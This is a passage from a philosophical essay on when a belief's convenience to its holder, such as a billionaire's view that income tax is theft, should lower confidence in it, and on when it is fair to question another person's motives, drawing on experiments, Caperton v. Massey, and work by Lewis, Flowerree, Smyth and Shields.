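Bullock and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gap between partisans' beliefs may be an illusion, because unpaid respondents use the questions to cheer for their party. If so, the doubt spreads less far than surveys suggest, since someone who is only cheering doesn't hold the convenient belief. Caplan had long argued that voters indulge their biases because they don't suffer for their mistakes, and he was delighted by the results. In his view, payment could make people think more carefully instead of revealing what they already thought.

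Later experiments found smaller effects. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) let participants look up information before answering, and found that cheering inflated the gap between the parties only modestly. Payment didn't change which sources people chose to consult. In 2023 Steve Rathje and colleagues reported that paying people to judge news headlines accurately reduced partisan bias by about 30%. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* lists whether money can neutralize such reasoning as an unsettled question. In the lawsuit experiments, plenty of bias remained even with a bonus for accuracy. Nobody can pay Connor for correctly answering whether income tax is theft, because there is no agreed answer to check his against. But Bernie could bet on how a tariff would affect wages in a particular poor country.

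For moral questions, the closest substitute may be the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose as though they did not know which of the affected people they would be. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) tested it in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. People who had first reasoned behind the veil were more willing to accept harm to one person to save several, and more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities. Most participants had nothing to gain either way, so the experiments show that the veil changes moral judgments, but not that it removes self-interest.

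A 2021 follow-up by Huang, Greene, Bazerman and others directly tested the effect of self-interest. They asked whether hospitals short of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic should give priority to younger patients. Older participants tended to oppose this, but favored it after considering what they would want if they didn't know their own age. The pattern appeared in two studies, of 414 and 1,276 people.

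Connor could ask what taxes he would choose if he were as likely to be a nurse as a billionaire. He would probably choose higher ones, but he could object that the test assumes the wrong theory of justice. Nozick complained that such reasoning ignores how people came to own what they have, which Connor thinks matters most. The veil of ignorance removes his self-interest, but it also changes the question. It would be a better check on a belief about which policy is best for everyone.

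Connor can't check his moral belief with a bet, and the other methods still depend partly on his own judgment. He could instead show his arguments to people with different interests. If readers with no stake in income tax find the arguments as convincing as he does, his wealth probably explains little of their appeal to him. Showing them to readers who would lose from abolishing the tax would be a stricter test, because those readers' interests bias them toward rejecting the arguments.

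### When someone else should decide

Courts don't rely on judges to detect their own bias. In 2002 a West Virginia jury awarded $50 million against the coal company A.T. Massey. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million supporting Brent Benjamin's campaign for a seat on the state's highest court. Benjamin won, refused to withdraw from the case, and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

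In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Benjamin should have stepped aside. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, didn't dispute that Benjamin had examined his motives and found himself impartial, and he didn't require proof of bias. Because a judge's search of his own motives is private, Kennedy thought the law needed an objective standard, which was whether "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness" showed too great a risk of bias.

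This is close to the first step of Worsnip's argument. Kennedy gave little weight to Benjamin's sincere belief that he was fair and inferred a probability of bias from his circumstances. Chief Justice John Roberts's dissent resembles the objection that the argument proves too much. He listed forty questions the majority had left open, such as how much money was too much, and predicted a flood of accusations against judges. The majority answered that the facts were extreme. Courts need a cutoff because a judge either hears a case or doesn't, but Connor can lower his confidence a little for a small risk of bias and more for a large one.

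A court can also replace a judge, but nobody else can decide what Connor believes. He could leave some decisions to others, for example by declining to sit on a commission on tax reform, but he would still have to decide how confident to be in his beliefs. Stepping aside also doesn't show that a judge was wrong about the law. When West Virginia's court reheard the Massey case without Benjamin, it overturned the award again, by four votes to one.

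## Questioning another person's motives

People usually bring up the convenience of a belief when the belief is someone else's. Suppose Ruth hears her neighbor Connor argue that income tax is theft and thinks, "He would say that." She has to decide whether her suspicion is evidence about his argument, whether she may act on it without telling him, and whether she may tell him. Psychologizing is setting aside the reasons a sincere person gives and explaining their belief by hidden motives or causes. It could be wrong to do this to someone even when the explanation is correct.

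Ruth has an advantage over Connor, because his money hasn't affected how she judges his arguments. But she knows less than he does about how he came to his view, and she may have her own wishes about tax.

### What a motive tells a listener

C. S. Lewis, in *Bulverism* (1944), complained that people no longer showed that an opponent was wrong before explaining why he was wrong. He traced the habit to an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who overheard his parents arguing. His father maintained that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anyone.

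Lewis imagines doing his accounts and concluding that he has a large balance at the bank. A critic who suspects wishful thinking can't test that suspicion by studying Lewis's psychology. The critic has to work through the sum, and Lewis's wishes become relevant only if it is wrong, as a possible explanation of the mistake.

A speaker's motives stop mattering once a listener can check everything. If a man bets that 91 is not prime and can prove it, his stake in the bet is no reason to doubt him. But suppose Lewis asked a friend for a loan, offered his bank balance as security and refused to show the accounts. The friend would be right to consider how badly Lewis wanted the money. If Ruth can follow Connor's argument but can't check it as she would a sum, her position is somewhere between these two cases.

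Lewis also points out that anyone can use Bulver's method. Critics dismissed his religion on the grounds that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in the next world. He could answer that modern people have every reason to hope that no such world exists. In politics, each side dismisses the other's economists by pointing to their motives. Lewis's objection is a good one when both sides have equally strong motives, since the suspicions then give a listener no reason to prefer either side. It is weaker when only one side has much at stake.

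In *Distrusting Reason* (1999), Hilary Kornblith argued that clever arguments from someone who is rationalizing may deserve little weight even when the listener can't find a flaw in them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give an example of rationalizing in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*. A newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that he is a fool, that he sold her wet newspapers last week, and that almost everyone keeps such money. She would have thought it plainly wrong for somebody else to keep the $20.

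Connor's excuses wouldn't be weak like Dana's. Schwitzgebel and Ellis quote Kornblith's point that many arguments depend on a sense of what is plausible, and that a motive can distort this sense. A rationalizer may therefore reason flawlessly from premises that he finds plausible only because they lead to the conclusion he wants.

Suppose half the arguments Ruth hears are sound. She never sees a flaw in a sound argument, and she spots the flaw in 60% of ordinary speakers' flawed ones. An argument in which she finds no flaw then has a 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%, chance of being sound. Connor has had years to polish his case, so she spots the flaw in only 20% of his flawed arguments, and the chance falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 56%. If his wishes also lead him to rely on weaker arguments, so that just 30% of them are sound, finding no flaw raises the chance only from 30% to 35%.

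The danger in Kornblith's advice is that someone who discounts every argument she can't answer will never learn from people cleverer than she is. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that quickly assuming others are rationalizing can be a way of rationalizing one's own refusal to listen. But they think some suspicion is justified before examining an argument. If a trade group for ice cream makers published a study finding that eating lots of ice cream adds three years to people's lives, a reader could reasonably look for a flaw and accept fairly light evidence of one.

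In a blog post on the same subject, Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider the reply that nobody should care why a philosopher holds her views if her arguments are good. They also consider whether a community may benefit from passionate advocates who defend their positions no matter what. Courts work roughly this way, since nobody expects the lawyers to be impartial. But a jury hears lawyers for both sides, while Ruth has heard only Connor.

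### Acting on a suspicion in private

A friend tells you that she supports a politician you despise. She cites his economic, education and energy policies, but you begin to suspect that she really supports him because she is racist and xenophobic. In *When to Psychologize?*, Amy Flowerree asks whether you may draw that conclusion. You would be judging your friend to be in "bad faith", by which Flowerree means that the reasons she gives are not what actually moves her and that she would disown an accurate account of what does. A sincere person can be in bad faith because she doesn't know herself well enough.

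Bad faith can also be partial. Jim rejects a job applicant, Kimi, because she is aggressive and loud. He then decides that another applicant, Chad, would fit in well because Chad is aggressive and loud. Jim may be right that Kimi's manner affected his decision, but it counted against her only because she is a woman, which he would sincerely deny.

This suggests a test for Connor, who says that nobody may take what a person has earned without that person's consent. Suppose a city offers to seize a row of houses so that his company can build a warehouse. If he saw nothing wrong with the offer, his principle would be like Jim's complaint about loudness, a reason that moves him only when it supports the answer he wants. If he turned the offer down, Ruth would have good evidence that the principle does move him. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose a similar check, asking whether the person would still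 find the justification good enough without the preference. They treat failing this check as a symptom of rationalization, not a definition.

Flowerree distinguishes bad faith from cases where some outside cause merely led a person to her reasons. A philosopher might reject a distinction because she went to Harvard and met the arguments against it there, but those arguments can still be what persuades her. Similarly, if wealth only put Connor in the company of libertarians, he is not in bad faith so long as their arguments would have persuaded him even without the money. Otherwise, he may be.

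Gascón (2020), in *Putting Reasons in their Place*, holds that we shouldn't identify reasons with the causes of beliefs, and that reasons are useful mainly in arguing with other people. On that view, Connor's arguments can be useful whatever caused his opinion, so one could doubt that this search for the real reason is worthwhile. But Ruth still needs to know how far to trust the parts of his case that she can't check, and the causes of his opinion bear on that.

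Flowerree thinks we should normally accept that the reasons a sincere person gives are her own. She thinks people have a right to offer reasons and have others consider them, and that when we psychologize someone, we shut their reasons out of the conversation. This can wrong them even if nobody says anything. If we treated an expert politely while ignoring his opinions, he would be right to feel insulted when he found out.

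Respecting people can also require us to notice when they are hungry or deceiving themselves. Flowerree imagines a woman who stubbornly insists on a restaurant an hour away. Her partner knows that she has a condition that causes low blood sugar and that she doesn't notice when it happens, so he suggests a granola bar. He can reasonably set her arguments aside for the moment, because he has seen this happen many times. In another example, Brad's boss, Sarah, criticizes his work, and he decides that she is just "hormonal". That is unreasonable even if her hormones are affecting her mood, because he is relying on a stereotype that has often been wrong.

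Flowerree holds that you may psychologize someone when you are in a position to know that she is in bad faith. Her membership in a suspect group isn't enough. Even if most people in a dominant group deceive themselves about racism, your friend may simply be badly informed, and you can't tell which from a casual conversation. If you had excellent evidence of bad faith and were still wrong, you would have an excuse, like someone who took a colleague's mislabeled lunch from the office fridge.

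Knowing that Connor is a billionaire who wants lower taxes falls far short of this standard. In the earlier example, it made the chance that he was biased only 55%. So Ruth may not dismiss him. But she need not ignore his wealth, because Flowerree leaves open how much weight to give another person's reasons. She can listen to his case and answer it on its merits, while giving his confidence less weight than she would give a schoolteacher's.

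Flowerree might be uneasy even about Ruth's suspicion of Connor, since she thinks that Brad's wondering whether Sarah is hormonal could wrong her if it led him to find her less credible. But Ruth's suspicion, unlike Brad's, doesn't depend on a stereotype with a bad record. If Worsnip is right, Connor himself should lower his confidence because of his wealth, and it would be strange if Ruth wronged him by thinking what he ought to think about his own reliability.

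### Saying it aloud

A man advises a friend at work to be mild and kind and to seem unambitious if she wants to get ahead. Someone overhears and says, "You're only saying those things because you're afraid she'll get the positions you want." Smyth (2021) uses this case in *A moral critique of psychological debunking* to ask when such remarks are justified. He objects that they humiliate people, which we shouldn't do without a good reason. He doesn't think they commit the genetic fallacy, because the bystander hasn't said that the advice is false.

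Smyth thinks people who question others' motives rarely have enough evidence to do so. He gives the example of the insult "snowflake", which implies that someone is too easily upset. Suppose a video shows students angrily demanding that a university fire a professor. The video is good evidence that they are angry at the professor, but not that they would get angry at almost anything. A critic could say that they must be overreacting because the professor did nothing wrong, but then the argument is about what the professor did, and the students' psychology is irrelevant.

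Smyth allows that a debunker might have a worthwhile aim, such as helping the person to change or warning others about him. But he thinks accusations are a poor way to achieve those aims, and that many debunkers only want to score points. Humiliated people become defensive, so a friend who gently raises the possibility of bias is more likely to help the person change. A public warning may convince only those who already distrusted him.

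He also worries about how debunking affects society. He cites an analysis of 50 years of data, which found that Americans had become at least five times as willing to attribute motives such as selfishness and closed-mindedness to supporters of the other party. The figure doesn't show that debunking caused the change, since people who had come to dislike the other party for other reasons would also suspect its motives more.

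Robin Hanson replies in *The Debunking of Debunking*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Smyth does what he criticizes, because he explains accusations about motives partly by saying that the accusers enjoy making them and want to look superior. Smyth exempts general claims about human motives from his criticism, but Hanson thinks a general claim humiliates more people at once. Hanson also thinks that hidden motives are common and relevant to many debates, though he admits that people who keep pointing them out tend to lose friends. He doesn't address Smyth's demand for evidence, which would be reasonable whatever Smyth's motives were.

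People don't treat every causal explanation of a belief as discrediting it. *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, by Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, reports five experiments on this. In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who learns that a certain part of his brain was active when he expressed a belief, such as that there is a God. Those who read that activity there usually accompanies false beliefs thought Michael should become less confident, while those who read that it usually accompanies true beliefs thought he should become more confident. People also took the explanation as support for the belief when it gave no information about accuracy.

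In later experiments, people treated an explanation of a belief as support for it if the explanation described a mechanism working normally, but not if it described one working abnormally. An appeal to abnormal functioning also made them more skeptical of explanations of beliefs they shared, and less skeptical of explanations of beliefs they rejected. This is the pattern Lewis complained about. But people may judge accusations of greed differently from explanations that cite brain regions or genes. An earlier study that Plunkett and colleagues cite is closer to Connor's case. It found that making mock jurors suspect a source of an ulterior motive was particularly effective in getting them to discount what the source had told them.

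So an accusation of bias may well persuade an audience, whether or not it is fair. This strengthens Smyth's case for caution, but it also explains why critics want to be able to make such accusations when they are fair.

In a March talk, *In Defense of Psychologizing*, Worsnip (2026) argues that psychologizing isn't necessarily uncivil or disrespectful, and that it is often the only practical way to criticize someone, because rebutting the reasons people give has limited effect. Ruth, for example, can't disprove Connor's premise that people have an absolute right to what they earn, and if she answers one of his arguments he will have another. A norm that allowed her to discuss only his stated reasons would be as convenient for him as Anti-Significance is.

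But before Ruth brings up Connor's money, she can ask what he thinks of the warehouse, or point out what his premise implies about an orphan who has earned nothing. This may change his mind, and his answers will give her better evidence of bad faith than his wealth does. If she does mention the money, she can say only what she knows, such as "You would save a fortune if people agreed with you." A listener can check that and take it into account, whereas "you only believe that because you're rich" is a guess about his motives. Connor will hear an insinuation in the first remark too, but he can answer it, for example by showing that he held the same view when he was poor.

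### Officials and billionaires

Shields (2026), in *Psychologizing, Authority, and Propaganda*, thinks Flowerree and Smyth have overlooked how much depends on who is being psychologized. He proposes psychologizing people in powerful formal positions of authority by default and being more hesitant about everyone else. Psychologizing people without such authority risks disenfranchising them, because it treats them as lacking the rational capacity to take part in politics as equals.

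Shields's rule clearly applies to Amy, since a Supreme Court justice has as much formal authority as almost anyone. The rule can't depend on officials being more biased than other people, since Kahan and his colleagues found that judges were less swayed by their political outlook than the public was. A better reason for the rule is that officials make decisions other people can't refuse, so the public has a strong interest in knowing their real motives. Shields's concern about disenfranchisement also hardly applies to Amy, who will keep deciding cases whatever people say about her.

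Smyth allows something similar for different reasons. He says that if a judge gave Black defendants 50% more jail time than others for the same crimes, critics would have good evidence and a pressing reason to expose him. That evidence is stronger than Amy's record, because it compares defendants who differ in race but committed the same crimes. Nobody has compared Amy's readings with the ones she would have given if the same words had served liberal ends. So Smyth would probably want more evidence before anyone accused her, while Shields would let her critics start by suspecting her.

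The rule gives odd results for the others. If Bernie holds a seat in Congress, then under it we should psychologize him by default, though his denial of a trade-off may be almost no evidence of bias. Connor has much more to gain from his belief than Bernie, but he holds no public office. He might have formal authority over thousands of employees, but not over tax law.

One could extend the rule to anyone with great political influence. Connor can pay for campaigns and research institutes, and calling him biased won't cost him his place in public life, so the risk of disenfranchisement is little reason not to suspect him. But influence comes in degrees, and people disagree about who has it. Connor's friends might say that union leaders, professors and popular podcasters are influential too, and soon everyone would be entitled to suspect all their opponents by default. A rule limited to formal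 office is easier to apply because both sides can agree on who holds it.

A narrower extension would cover people who spend large sums to change the law in their own favor. Don Blankenship, the coal executive in the West Virginia case, held no public office either. His spending on the judge's campaign was on record, and people could reasonably ask about his motives without claiming to know his mind. They could reasonably ask the same about Connor if he paid for a campaign to abolish income tax. If he only argues with Ruth over the fence, she has much less reason to ask about his motives, and she should answer his arguments first.
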